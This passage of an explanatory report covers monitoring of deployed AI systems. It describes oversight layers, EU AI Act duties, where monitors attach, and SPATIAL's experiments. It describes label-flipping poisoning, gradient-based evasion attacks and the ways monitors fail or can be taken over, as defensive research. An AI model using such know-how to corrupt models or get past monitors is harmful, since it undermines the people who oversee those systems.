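# Human-in-the-loop monitoring of deployed AI systems: measuring trustworthy properties at inference time

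## What is monitored, and who watches

In human-in-the-loop monitoring, software measures how an AI system behaves while people are using it, and an organisation of people reads the results and has the authority to correct an output, restrict the system or switch it off. This monitoring exists because an AI model can fail without crashing. It returns a wrong, unfair or manipulated answer in the same format as a good one, so whoever receives the answer has no outward reason to doubt it.

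### A tool that reads head scans

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull. An emergency patient has a CT scan of the head. The images go to an AI model, which returns a probability that the scan shows bleeding, marks the suspect region and may move the case up the radiologist's queue. This step, in which a trained model produces an output from a new input, is called inference. The radiologist then looks at the images, accepts or ignores the flag, and signs a report. The scan's label is the correct answer, bleeding or no bleeding, and nobody knows it at the moment of inference.

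A hospital that wants to know whether the tool is worth using has to look at several trustworthy properties, meaning qualities that bear on whether a system deserves trust. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, a review for practitioners, call accuracy far from sufficient and add robustness, generalisation, explainability, transparency, reproducibility, fairness, privacy and accountability. They define robustness as the ability to deal with execution errors, faulty inputs or unseen data, which for a head scan might mean coping with a patient who moved. Fairness depends partly on whether the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another, and explainability on whether the radiologist can find out why it flagged a scan. Another property is calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the tool is well calibrated,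 about 80% of the scans it gives an 80% probability of bleeding will show bleeding. Li and colleagues note that data privacy may get in the way of a detailed explanation, and that pursuing fairness may reduce accuracy or robustness for some groups, so a hospital that monitors only one property can miss declines in others.

A monitor is software that observes the running system and computes a signal about one of these properties. SPATIAL, a European research project, uses the term "AI sensor" for a monitor that developers build into an application to measure one property. A very simple monitor for the head-scan tool would count flags. Suppose the tool usually flags 12 scans in 100, and one week it flags 25. Something has changed, but nobody can tell from the count alone whether the cause is the patients, the scanner or the model. The signal appears on a dashboard, and the software may send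 an alert if the signal crosses a set threshold. An operator is the person who watches the signals and has the authority to act on them. A reviewer is an operator who checks single outputs, usually those a monitor has flagged.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Before release, the developer runs the model on scans with known labels and counts the errors. The count holds for scans like those in the test, but hospitals later buy new scanners, change their imaging protocols or begin to receive different patients. This is drift, a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and right answers. Li and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which need extra work on perception at night and in rain because a system that works in sunshine may not work in those conditions. Gaube and colleagues note that a model may underperform on head scans that show motion,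 streaks, traces of earlier surgery or calcifications. The right answer can also change while the image stays the same, for example when a new guideline changes which findings count as urgent.

Some systems also give different outputs for the same input. If the head-scan tool uses a language model to draft a report, the model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so two runs on the same scan can produce different texts. A test before release samples only some of the texts the model could produce.

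Labels arrive late after release, which makes it hard for the hospital to keep counting errors. The radiologist's signed report is an imperfect substitute for the label, since the radiologist may have seen the tool's flag before writing it. A more reliable label requires a second reading, a follow-up scan or information about the patient's later course, and for some patients nobody ever checks again. In other uses, such as lending, the wait is longer. A bank takes years to learn whether its borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

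A wrong output does not raise an error message. If the images fail to reach the AI server, one of the technical failures Gaube and colleagues list, the result is missing and someone can notice the gap. If the images arrive and the model overlooks a bleed, the screen shows an unflagged scan, just as it would for a healthy patient. The missing flag may even reassure a radiologist who relies on the tool to sort the queue. Li and colleagues describe deliberate attacks that perturb the input so that the model errs, and the resulting output can also look ordinary. The relevant measure in all these cases is detection delay, the time between the start of a failure and the moment a responsible person knows of it.

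### Task layer and oversight layer

Gaube and colleagues developed a framework to specify who is responsible for noticing problems. It grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. The framework defines oversight as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign and train people. Under this framework, oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the presence of a person is not enough to show that it works.

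The framework has two layers. The task layer includes the work, here reading head scans, along with the AI system, the people who use it, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer includes the job of watching that work, the technology that helps (monitors, logs, dashboards), the people assigned to watch, and their own organisation. The overseers receive information from the task layer, assess the risk, intervene if they think it necessary, and keep watching to see the effect. One person can have roles in both layers, as a radiologist does when using the tool and overriding its errors.

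Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. Filled in for the head-scan tool, they look like this:

| Level | Who acts | What they look at | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | The flag, probability and highlighted region for one scan, beside the images | Continuously, during clinical work | Override or ignore the output, look again, ask for a second opinion, escalate |
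| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Alert rates, error patterns, clusters of overrides, incident reports | At weekly or monthly reviews, and after an incident, a sudden shift or an update | Recalibrate or retrain the model, change protocols, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse-event notices, reports from the other levels | At periodic audits, and after serious incidents | Order retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

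The paper's general definition of compliance oversight has officers monitoring in real time, which doesn't fit the audits in its worked example. The audits seem more plausible, since much of what reaches a compliance officer, such as a negligence claim or a notice of an adverse event, exists only after something has gone wrong.

The levels depend on one another. A radiologist who dismisses several false alarms in one shift can correct those reports but not the model. If she reports the pattern, a safety team can check whether it began with, for example, a change in scanning protocol. A governance committee can limit the tool to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it and inform the vendor. Each handover takes time. If reviews are monthly, drift that starts the day after one review can continue for almost a month before the next, unless an incident prompts an earlier one. Some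 failures are visible only at the systemic level, because no single scan can show that the tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. However, Gaube and colleagues warn that averages can mask clinically important errors.

How often people check the system differs in other uses. In the same paper's example of automated insulin delivery, the user checks the device several times an hour, while clinicians and maintainers look at the aggregate figures every quarter or after a safety incident.

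The framework's designers tried it out by filling in a template for four domains (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis). This exposed problems, including a risk in the hiring case that responsibility would blur between two formally designated overseers. But the head-scan arrangement is an illustration, not a working hospital, so it cannot show that a hospital organised this way would catch more missed bleeds. Gaube and colleagues also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents (systems that carry out a task over several steps, often by calling other software) interact. Overseers may have to work afterwards from the trace, which is the stored record of the steps, tool calls and outputs of one run.

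### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" often refers to two different arrangements, which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes in her contribution to the Dagstuhl report by Langer and colleagues. With a human in the loop, a person approves each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene in exceptional cases.

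The head-scan tool can involve both at once. The diagnosis has a human in the loop, because no report leaves the department until a radiologist signs it. If the hospital lets the tool reorder the queue automatically, that decision has at most a human on the loop, because a patient whose bleed the tool missed may already have waited longer by the time the radiologist opens the scan. Requiring a person to approve each output limits how many cases the system can handle. Monitoring without approving each output scales better, but some bad outputs will take effect before anyone sees them. How many depends largely on the monitors, and on whether the overseer looks at every output or only a sample.

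### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally requires parts of this arrangement for high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, along with AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 covers how a system is designed, so it applies mainly to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation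 bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to Lauber-Rönsberg's summary, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. She adds that the Act does not require private end-users to conduct oversight. The insulin user in the earlier example therefore has a real-time role in the framework but no legal duty to oversee the system. Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the system after sale, following a written plan.

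In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start dates for the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' stated reason was delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A head-scan tool that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, or part of one, would fall under the later date. Even then, Article 14 may not apply to it in full, because the Commission can limit the article where product law already gives equivalent protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

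These new dates cover Articles 14 and 26 but not Article 72, which is in a different chapter and keeps the general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so Article 72's duty to monitor systems after sale presumably applies to few systems before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template.

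### Seven kinds of evidence

Seven kinds of evidence bear on whether monitoring works, which neither the framework nor the law settles. Prototype systems can show that engineers can attach a monitor to a running application, and how much computing time it takes, but not that this makes anyone safer. Theory can establish what a monitor could infer without labels, and how many alerts a given number of reviewers could handle, as long as its assumptions hold. Benchmark tests run monitors against failures that researchers have planted or collected, so their detection rates apply only to those failures. Experiments with people, some of which treat oversight as signal detection (telling faulty outputs from sound ones under uncertainty), can show whether changing the screen or the task helps people catch more errors, usually in a setting simpler than real work. Records from systems in use show what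 happened to actual patients or customers, but seldom what would have happened without the monitor. Surveys, focus groups and workshops, including the material in NIST AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, show what practitioners say they do and lack. Incident reports can trace in detail how one failure stayed unnoticed, but not how common such failures are, because failures that nobody ever notices are never reported.

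## Prototype systems: how a monitor is attached to a running application

A developer who adds a monitor to an AI application has to decide where to put it. The position affects how long users wait for an answer, what data the monitor can use, whether it can hold back a bad output, and what happens to the application if the monitor breaks.

### Where the monitor can sit

The most direct way to attach a monitor is to call it from the application's own code. When the head-scan tool described earlier receives a CT scan, it runs the model, obtains a probability of bleeding, and passes the scan and the probability to a monitoring function, which might check whether the image resembles those the model was trained on. The application waits for the result before showing the flag to the radiologist. Because the function runs inside the same program, it can withhold the flag and, if the developer has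 the model itself, read the model's internal values. But the radiologist has to wait for the monitor as well as the model, and a bug in the monitor can crash the whole application.

Developers can avoid most of this by running the monitor as a separate process beside the model. The application shows the flag immediately and sends a copy of the scan and the output to the monitor, which computes its signal a little later. If the monitor crashes, flags keep appearing unmonitored. The monitor has only the data that the application copies to it, and it can block an output only if the application waits for its signal, which brings the delay back.

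A gateway is a server through which all requests to a model pass. It receives the scan first and can reject it if the file is damaged or has the wrong format. Otherwise, it forwards the scan to the model, receives and checks the probability, and sends it to the radiologist's screen. One gateway can cover models from several vendors without any change to their code. It works only with inputs and outputs, so it suits monitors that don't need the model's internal values. If the gateway fails, no scan reaches the model unless the engineers have built a way to bypass it.

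Another option is to run a second model in parallel. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a Swedish consortium of companies, public agencies and research institutes, describes shadow deployment, in which a new model processes the same inputs as the current one without affecting what users receive. Teams usually use it to test the new model before release, but it can also work as a monitor if software compares the two models' probabilities for each scan and sends large disagreements to a reviewer. This roughly doubles the computing if the models are of similar size. It also misses errors that the models share, which are likely when developers trained both on similar data.

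A batch job analyzes stored logs. The application records each scan and output, and every night a program reads the day's records, along with any labels that have arrived. This adds almost no delay for the radiologist, so the program can run slow analyses and compare groups of patients. However, it can't stop an output that a radiologist has already seen, and if the tool misses a bleed at nine in the morning, the case enters the analysis that night at the earliest. If the job crashes, engineers can run it again, provided the logs are intact.

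Applications built on language models usually combine several of these arrangements. Suppose the hospital uses a language model to draft the radiology report. An input filter, which can be a set of rules or a smaller model, first checks the request for problems such as hidden instructions in a pasted document. The language model then writes the draft, and an output filter checks it for errors such as findings that the radiologist never mentioned. If the draft fails the check, the application can request a new one or show none. The software also stores a trace of each step, so a reviewer can later tell whether an error came from a retrieved document, a tool call or the model's own text.

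Output filters raise a timing problem because many applications show text as the model writes it. A filter that needs the complete draft makes the user wait for the whole answer, while one that checks a passage at a time may let through the start of a bad answer. For an AI agent, the check has to come before each tool call, because the application can remove text from the screen but may be unable to undo a sent message or a deleted file.

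| Position of the monitor | Added delay | Access to model internals | Can it block an output? | If the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call in the application code | The monitor's full running time | Yes, if the developer has the model | Yes | The application may crash or hang |
| Separate process | Very little, unless the application waits | Only what the application passes on | Only if the application waits | Outputs continue without monitoring |
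| Gateway | An extra network step, plus the checks | Usually none | Yes | Requests stop, unless there is a bypass |
| Second model in parallel | Very little, unless the application waits | Not needed for comparing outputs | Only if the application waits | Comparisons stop and outputs continue |
| Batch job over logs | Almost none | Only what the logs contain | No | Results come late |
| Language-model filters and traces | The filters' running time; traces add little | Usually none, if an outside company runs the model | Filters can, traces cannot | Outputs stop or continue unchecked, depending on the design; a lost trace leaves no record |

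Developers of any monitor that can block outputs must decide in advance what happens when it stops working. They can let all outputs through unchecked (failing open) or hold them all back (failing closed). If the head-scan tool fails closed, radiologists read scans without flags, as they did before the hospital bought it. For automated insulin delivery, both choices are dangerous because the patient needs insulin and can also be harmed by a wrong dose. Jönsson and colleagues list ways to soften the choice, including circuit breakers (software that stops sending requests to a failing component) and fallbacks to a safer model. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends keeping the most safety-critical protection on the machine itself, so that it still works when a remote monitor fails.

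### How SPATIAL works

*AI Sensors and Dashboards* (Flores, 2024) proposes the AI sensor, a monitor split into a small interface inside the application and a back end on another machine that does the calculation. The split keeps the application light and lets developers replace a metric without changing the application. Flores considers this useful because the available technical measurements do not yet match the legal requirements for trustworthy AI and will have to change. He also expects that one property will often need several sensors. Fairness, for example, can be measured in the raw training data and again in the decisions of the finished model.

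SPATIAL is a working prototype of this idea, backed by 13 European universities, institutes and companies. *The SPATIAL Architecture* (Ragab, Westberg and colleagues, 2024) describes AI sensors as application programming interfaces (APIs), the standard way for one program to request a service from another. Developers can put a sensor in the application's source code or run it as a separate process.

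A measurement goes through these steps:

1. The sensor sends a request, with the model or data to analyse, to a gateway built on the open-source software Kong.
2. Kong forwards the request to a micro-service, a small independent program that computes one metric.
3. The micro-service returns its result through the gateway, and the dashboard shows it as a number, chart or explanation.
4. An operator who finds a problem changes the training data, the algorithm or its settings, and the developers train a new version of the model.
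5. The sensors measure the new version.

Each micro-service runs in its own container, a package that holds the program and everything it needs to run, so developers can add a metric or give a busy micro-service more computing power without rebuilding the rest. The metrics in the version Ragab and colleagues tested covered performance (such as accuracy and precision), explanations of the model's outputs, and resilience to attack.

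Kong carries the sensors' requests for measurements but not the users' requests to the application, so SPATIAL cannot block a bad output. Its sensors also run periodically, for example whenever the developers update the model or change a step in how it is built. That makes SPATIAL mostly a tool for systemic oversight. A sensor that runs only after updates would miss many of the failures that monitoring is meant to catch. For example, a hospital's purchase of a new scanner would not trigger a measurement, because the model stays the same.

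Flores notes that an attack can come between updates, so sensors have to measure often, but frequent measurement uses energy and slows the application. He leaves open how often they should measure. He also thinks AI sensors are unlikely to monitor unintended changes in data, such as images corrupted by a faulty camera, because developers already have methods for cleaning data before training. But cleaning the training data does not help when the camera breaks after release. If Flores is right about how people will use AI sensors, the sensors will protect more against attacks than against drift.

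### SHAP and LIME

Much of SPATIAL's evidence comes from two methods that explain a model's outputs by changing the input and observing how the output changes.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the credit for an output among the input features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose a fall detector uses two features, the peak acceleration of a phone and how long the phone then lies still. With neither feature known, the model gives an average fall probability of 10%. With only the peak known it gives 40%, with only the stillness 20%, and with both 90%. Adding the peak first raises the probability by 30 percentage points (from 10% to 40%), and adding it after the stillness raises it by 70 (from 20% to 90%). SHAP averages the two and credits the peak with 50 points. The same calculation credits the stillness with 30, and the two credits add up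 to the 80-point difference between the average output and this one.

To treat a feature as unknown, the software usually fills in values from other records and averages the results. The number of combinations of known and unknown features doubles with each extra feature, reaching about 2.1 million for a model with 21 features. In practice, the software therefore either estimates the contributions from a sample or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

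LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near a single input. It makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients indicate which features raised or lowered the output. For an image, LIME divides the picture into patches and hides different combinations of them. SPATIAL also offers a related method, occlusion sensitivity, which covers one area of the image at a time and records how much the output changes.

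Neither method needs labels, which makes both attractive for monitoring a deployed system. But they show what the model relied on, not whether its answer was right. They also need a lot of computation, because a single explanation can require hundreds or thousands of model runs.

### Fall detection with flipped labels

Ragab and colleagues first tested SPATIAL on a mobile application that detects falls by elderly people and automatically makes an emergency call. They trained five types of model on a public dataset of 11,771 acceleration samples from 30 people, covering nine everyday activities and eight kinds of fall. Logistic regression reached 73% accuracy, a decision tree reached 90%, and the other three (a random forest and two neural networks) reached 97%.

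The researchers then poisoned the training data by flipping labels at random, so that some falls were labeled as everyday activity and some everyday activity as falls. They flipped between 1% and 50% of the labels, retrained the models each time, and tested them on clean data. Average performance in detecting falls dropped from 90% to 75% as the share of flipped labels rose. The random forest was the most robust. It still had 93% accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, but at 40% its performance fell so far that Ragab and colleagues call it unusable.

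To see whether a monitor could reveal the poisoning, they computed a signal from the SHAP explanations of one of the neural networks. For each fall in the test data, they found the five most similar samples and measured how much the explanations differed. A healthy model's explanations should be similar for similar movements. The signal was the average difference, and it was greater at higher poisoning rates.

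This is a modest result. The researchers planted the errors, so they knew when the attack began and how large it was. They did not set a threshold for an alert or report how much the signal varies when developers retrain a healthy model on fresh data. Without that comparison, an operator could not tell a poisoned model from an ordinary update. The test also relied on a clean set of known falls. With such a set, an operator can measure the loss of accuracy directly and has less need for the SHAP signal. The signal would be more useful in deployment, where labels are missing, but Ragab and colleagues did not test it there.

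### Network traffic under attack

The second application classifies what people are doing online (browsing, using interactive web services or watching video) from 21 features of their network traffic, such as the share of data sent under each transmission protocol. The dataset had only 382 records, 304 of them browsing. Before any attack, a neural network reached 96% accuracy, and two models built from many decision trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, reached 94%. A program that always answered "browsing" would be right for about 80% of the records, which makes these figures less impressive.

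Ragab and colleagues first tried an evasion attack, which alters a model's inputs but not the model itself. They used the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether raising or lowering each feature would increase the model's error, then changes each feature slightly in that direction. On 103 test records altered this way, accuracy fell to 71% for the neural network, 72% for LightGBM and 54% for XGBoost. Always answering "browsing" would score higher than any of these on the full dataset.

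SHAP explanations also changed. For browsing, the importance of the UDP protocol in the neural network fell by around 16%, and that of the TCP protocol almost doubled. Ragab and colleagues concede that such a shift does not show what caused it or how much performance the model has lost. They therefore added two resilience metrics. Impact measures the damage an attack does, and complexity measures the effort it takes.

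Impact and complexity both have weaknesses as monitoring signals. Impact is the share of altered records that the model gets wrong. For the evasion attack, it was 29% for the neural network, 28% for LightGBM and 45% for XGBoost, almost exactly the error rates already given by the accuracy figures. Complexity was the computing time needed to produce an altered record, about 38 microseconds. It was the same for all three models because the researchers generated the attack on the neural network alone, so it cannot be used to compare how hard the models are to attack.

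Ragab and colleagues also poisoned the training data by swapping or flipping labels and by adding 5,000 synthetic records. Impact and complexity both rose with the amount of poisoning, but complexity rose by definition, because for poisoning attacks they define it as the percentage of the training data the attacker has altered. A real operator would not know that percentage. Developers can use these metrics to compare models before release by deliberately attacking each one, but an operator cannot use them to detect an attack under way.

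Ottun's doctoral thesis, discussed below, also proposes AntiVenom, a detector that checks a device's processor frequency and temperature for signs of poisoning. AntiVenom belongs with the benchmark tests of monitors.

### What monitoring costs in delay and computing

The response-time measurements are stronger evidence because they test the prototype itself. Ragab and colleagues ran the gateway and five micro-services on six machines and used another computer on the same network to simulate many simultaneous users. On numerical data such as network records, a SHAP explanation took 228.6 milliseconds on average and a LIME explanation 243.4 with 100 simultaneous requests, while the impact metric took about 1,600 milliseconds with close to 100. The explanation services could not handle 100 simultaneous requests for images, so the researchers tested them with 5 to 25. LIME then took more than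 a second, and the time rose steadily with the number of users.

Ottun (2025), in *Practical Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence with Human Oversight*, the doctoral thesis of one of SPATIAL's developers, reports further load tests. Its heading places them "in the wild", but Ottun describes a controlled setup with up to 100 simulated users. The results varied widely with the task:

| What the monitor computed | Average response time |
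|---|---|
| SHAP explanation | 228.6 ms |
| LIME explanation | 243.4 ms |
| Numerical metrics, including fairness | About 1,600 ms |
| Charts of fairness and other metrics | About 16,900 ms |
| Simulated poisoning attack, including retraining | 18,041 ms |

The SHAP and LIME averages are identical to the 2024 figures, so they are presumably the same measurements rather than an independent repetition. The new information is mainly about charts, which took roughly ten times as long to generate as the numbers behind them because the software had to draw and export each image. Ottun suggests producing charts in the background.

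One component adds random noise to protect personal data when many devices train a shared model. When it calculated the right amount of noise for every request, requests timed out as the load grew. The developers fixed this by calculating the amount once, in the first round of training, and reusing it.

Whether these times are acceptable depends on where the monitor is attached. An extra quarter of a second for a SHAP explanation would hardly matter to a radiologist opening a scan, even if the application waited for it. A chart that takes 17 seconds is fine in a weekly review but too slow in a call that every output has to wait for. The fast results for numerical data probably don't carry over to the head-scan tool, because a CT examination contains many images.

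Ragab and colleagues describe the delays for numerical data as tolerable for users and suitable for continuous monitoring, yet they conclude that the analysis as a whole is so slow and resource-intensive that it is "unsuitable for critical applications". These assessments are hard to reconcile. The second seems safer, because the fall detector is a critical application and neither the paper nor the thesis reports what happened to its emergency calls while the monitors were running.

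Delay is also only part of the cost. The test system's gateway and four of its micro-services had 52 virtual processors between them, and the impact metric had its own machine with a graphics processor and 128 GB of memory. Ragab and colleagues found that they could not simply run the monitors on an application's existing servers, and that every added component makes the application harder to develop and maintain. (Practitioners' own trouble with integration is a matter for the surveys.)

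Flores points out that AI sensors need access to the model, its data and the process that builds it, so an attacker who takes over the monitoring gains that access too. Developers could reduce this risk by computing on encrypted data or using a protected area of the processor, but both options require extra computing, and protected areas restrict which programming languages and other software developers can use.

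### What the prototype shows about operators

SPATIAL is meant to help people oversee AI, but there is very little evidence on whether it does. Ragab and colleagues measured the software but did not study operators. They describe their dashboard as basic and leave evaluating how people perceive it to future work.

The companion paper *SPATIAL* (Ottun, Marasinghe and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that it demonstrates how human oversight can improve users' understanding of AI, but it reports no participants, tasks or measurements of understanding. It presents a workflow in which the user logs in, selects a type of stakeholder, uploads a dataset or a finished model, and receives charts and text about its properties. A language model adapts the wording to the user's expertise, and the user can compare two versions of a model side by side. This shows that the workflow runs, but the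 paper does not test whether it helps anyone make better decisions.

A fairness analysis that Ottun and colleagues ran on the fall-detection data shows why that gap is serious. The disparity between groups in the model's predictions was −0.375 for age and 0.03 for gender, where zero would mean no difference. The dashboard also gave "fairness scores" of 0.375 for age and 0.030 for gender. These are the same numbers without the minus sign, so a higher score appears to mean a larger disparity. Yet Ottun and colleagues interpret the positive scores as a sign of fair practice. If the people who built the dashboard can read the scores this way, an operator with less training could easily conclude that the model treats age groups equally when the figures suggest it does not.

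Flores also expects that users could come to take an AI system's behaviour for granted and rarely check the dashboard. He still sees a use for dashboards in audits before release and in responding faster to cyberattacks. He thinks that end users should be able to inspect a model and give feedback, but that only designated experts should change it, because human tuning can introduce new biases or security holes.

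Ottun notes that the thesis mainly covers classical machine learning and deep learning, and that language models raise additional concerns such as hallucination (confident statements that are false). Although SPATIAL uses a language model to reword explanations, its experiments do not show that AI sensors can monitor one.

### The dispute over a single trust score

A dashboard with a dozen metrics is hard to read, and one way to simplify it is to combine them into a single trust score. Ragab and colleagues think a standard score would let developers know what level of trustworthiness an application has to reach before release, and would let people compare applications.

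Existing scores fall short because they treat all properties as the same kind of thing, although an error rate, a disparity between groups and the effort needed for an attack have no common unit. In SPATIAL, the unit can vary even within one metric, as complexity is a time for evasion attacks and a percentage for poisoning attacks. To add such quantities, someone has to convert them to a common scale and decide how much each one counts.

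An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose two fall detectors are each rated from 0 to 1 on accuracy and fairness. The first scores 0.95 and 0.55, and the second scores 0.75 on both. Both average 0.75, but the first may fail a particular group of users much more often. The first scores higher overall if accuracy counts double, but lower if fairness does. The right weights depend on the use, which makes it difficult to certify all applications on one scale. Flores, for instance, thinks fairness matters a great deal in employment, healthcare and finance, but may matter less for a delivery drone.

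Flores proposes letting AI sensors negotiate with one another until they reach a balance that suits the application. Nobody has built this in SPATIAL, and a person would still have to choose the rule for how much accuracy the sensors give up for more fairness. Automatic negotiation could make that choice harder to notice, although Flores suggests that the sensors could negotiate in ordinary language so that people can read the exchange.

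*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* opposes merging unlike kinds of evidence into one score. It recommends stating a specific claim about the system and showing which evidence and assumptions support it. The survey does propose six overall levels of trustworthiness, but a system has to meet requirements on five separate dimensions to reach a given level, so good performance cannot make up for poor safety. Each level applies only to a particular system, task and setting. A monitoring dashboard could similarly keep its metrics separate and set a minimum for each. An operator could then see which property had failed, and a good result on another metric would not cancel the alert.

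### What to specify for each monitored condition

A metric on a dashboard is of little use unless someone has decided what to do when it changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what developers should write down for every condition they monitor: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person with authority to confirm or resolve the problem. The list was written for robots but applies equally well to other AI systems.

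For the head-scan tool, which usually flags 12 scans in 100, an entry might look like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Patients and scanner settings resemble those in the test before release |
| Signal | Share of scans flagged over the past seven days, updated every morning |
| Threshold | Below 6 or above 20 in 100 |
| Response | Stop the tool from reordering the queue, and check the scanner settings and a sample of recent scans |
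| Deadline | One hour to restore the normal queue, two working days to find the cause |
| Responsible person | The senior radiologist on duty, who can suspend the tool |

SPATIAL's experiments supply only part of such an entry. They include a signal, the SHAP measure for the fall detector, which is based on the assumption that similar movements should have similar explanations. They don't specify a threshold, response, deadline or responsible person. The threshold is hard to choose because a strict one produces more alerts than reviewers have time for.

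The deadline for detecting and responding to an anomaly depends on how quickly harm can follow. The survey points out that detection achieves nothing if the response comes too late to intervene safely. A nightly batch job may catch a slow change in the patient population soon enough, but not a fall detector that has stopped making emergency calls.

The entry should also cover failures of the monitor itself. According to the survey, monitors can fail through gaps in coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds, interrupted service or too many alerts. In the head-scan example, the hospital could treat a missing morning count as an alert and send it to the same senior radiologist. Otherwise, a week in which the monitor had stopped working would look the same as a week without problems.

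## Theory: measuring a property without knowing the right answers

Operators of a deployed AI system most want to know its current error rate, but they cannot count errors without labels. They do have the new inputs, the model's outputs and stated confidence, and a set of labelled cases from before release. Statisticians have found several ways to estimate accuracy or fairness from these data. Each method assumes that something has stayed the same since release, and operators often cannot check that assumption with the data they have.

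### Population stability index

The usual substitute for counting errors is to check whether the inputs have changed. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, explain that teams use drift as a proxy for performance because labels are so often missing. Banks have long done this for credit scores with the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the inputs into categories and compares each category's share at release, p, with its share now, q:

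PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p), summed over all categories

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so each category's term is positive or zero, and the index is zero only if every category has the same share in both datasets. Continuous inputs such as age must first be divided into bins. For images, a hospital could apply the index to facts about each scan, such as the scanner model or the patient's age group.

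Suppose a model's inputs are split evenly between two groups at release, and the split later moves to 60/40. The first group contributes 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.018, and the second contributes −0.1 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.022. The index is the sum, about 0.04.

Practitioners usually judge the size of the index by a rule of thumb. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), the common version treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more as a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper limit at 0.2 instead. The two rules can classify the same change differently. In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) gives an invented example in which a language model sorts bank customers' requests into five categories,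 and the share of balance inquiries rises from 25% to 40% while others shrink. The index for these figures is 0.201, which is a significant change under one rule and a small one under the other.

Ba's larger complaint is that neither limit has a statistical basis, because the index also depends on the number of cases and categories. Two samples from an unchanged population rarely match exactly, so the index is usually above zero even without drift. If the population has not changed, and there are n cases in the old sample, m in the new one and r categories, nm/(n+m) × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. This standard result gives the range to expect by chance. In the two-group example, this quantity would exceed 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. With 1,000 cases in each sample, an index of 0.04 gives about 20, so the mix has almost certainly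 changed, although the change would be ignored under the rule of thumb. With 100 cases in each, the same index gives about 2, which could easily be chance. With ten categories and 100 cases in each sample, the index averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

Some analysts multiply the index by m alone, which is correct only if the old shares are known exactly. Ba calculates that with five categories and two samples of equal size, this mistake raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

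The index has other weaknesses:

- If a category is empty in one sample but not in the other, the index is infinite. Analysts may drop the term or merge categories, and either choice changes the result.
- A small category can dominate. One that shrinks from 8% of cases to 0.5% adds 0.21 by itself. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) compares the index with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69) but reacts less to real shifts.
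- The choice of bins affects the value. With a single bin, the index is always zero.
- Testing many features multiplies false alarms. If a team tests 20 unrelated features at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the test results by strength and sets the strictest limit for the strongest result and gradually looser limits for the weaker ones. This caps the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

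A chi-square test also doesn't measure how important a difference is. With 100,000 cases in each sample, a two-group index of 0.0001 would be statistically significant, but no operator would want to act on it.

### Why drift and failure can come apart

Suppose the model in the two-group example is right 95% of the time in the first group and 75% of the time in the second, which gives 85% overall accuracy at release. When the mix moves to 60/40, more cases come from the easier group, so overall accuracy rises to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 75% = 87%. The index has detected a real change that improved accuracy.

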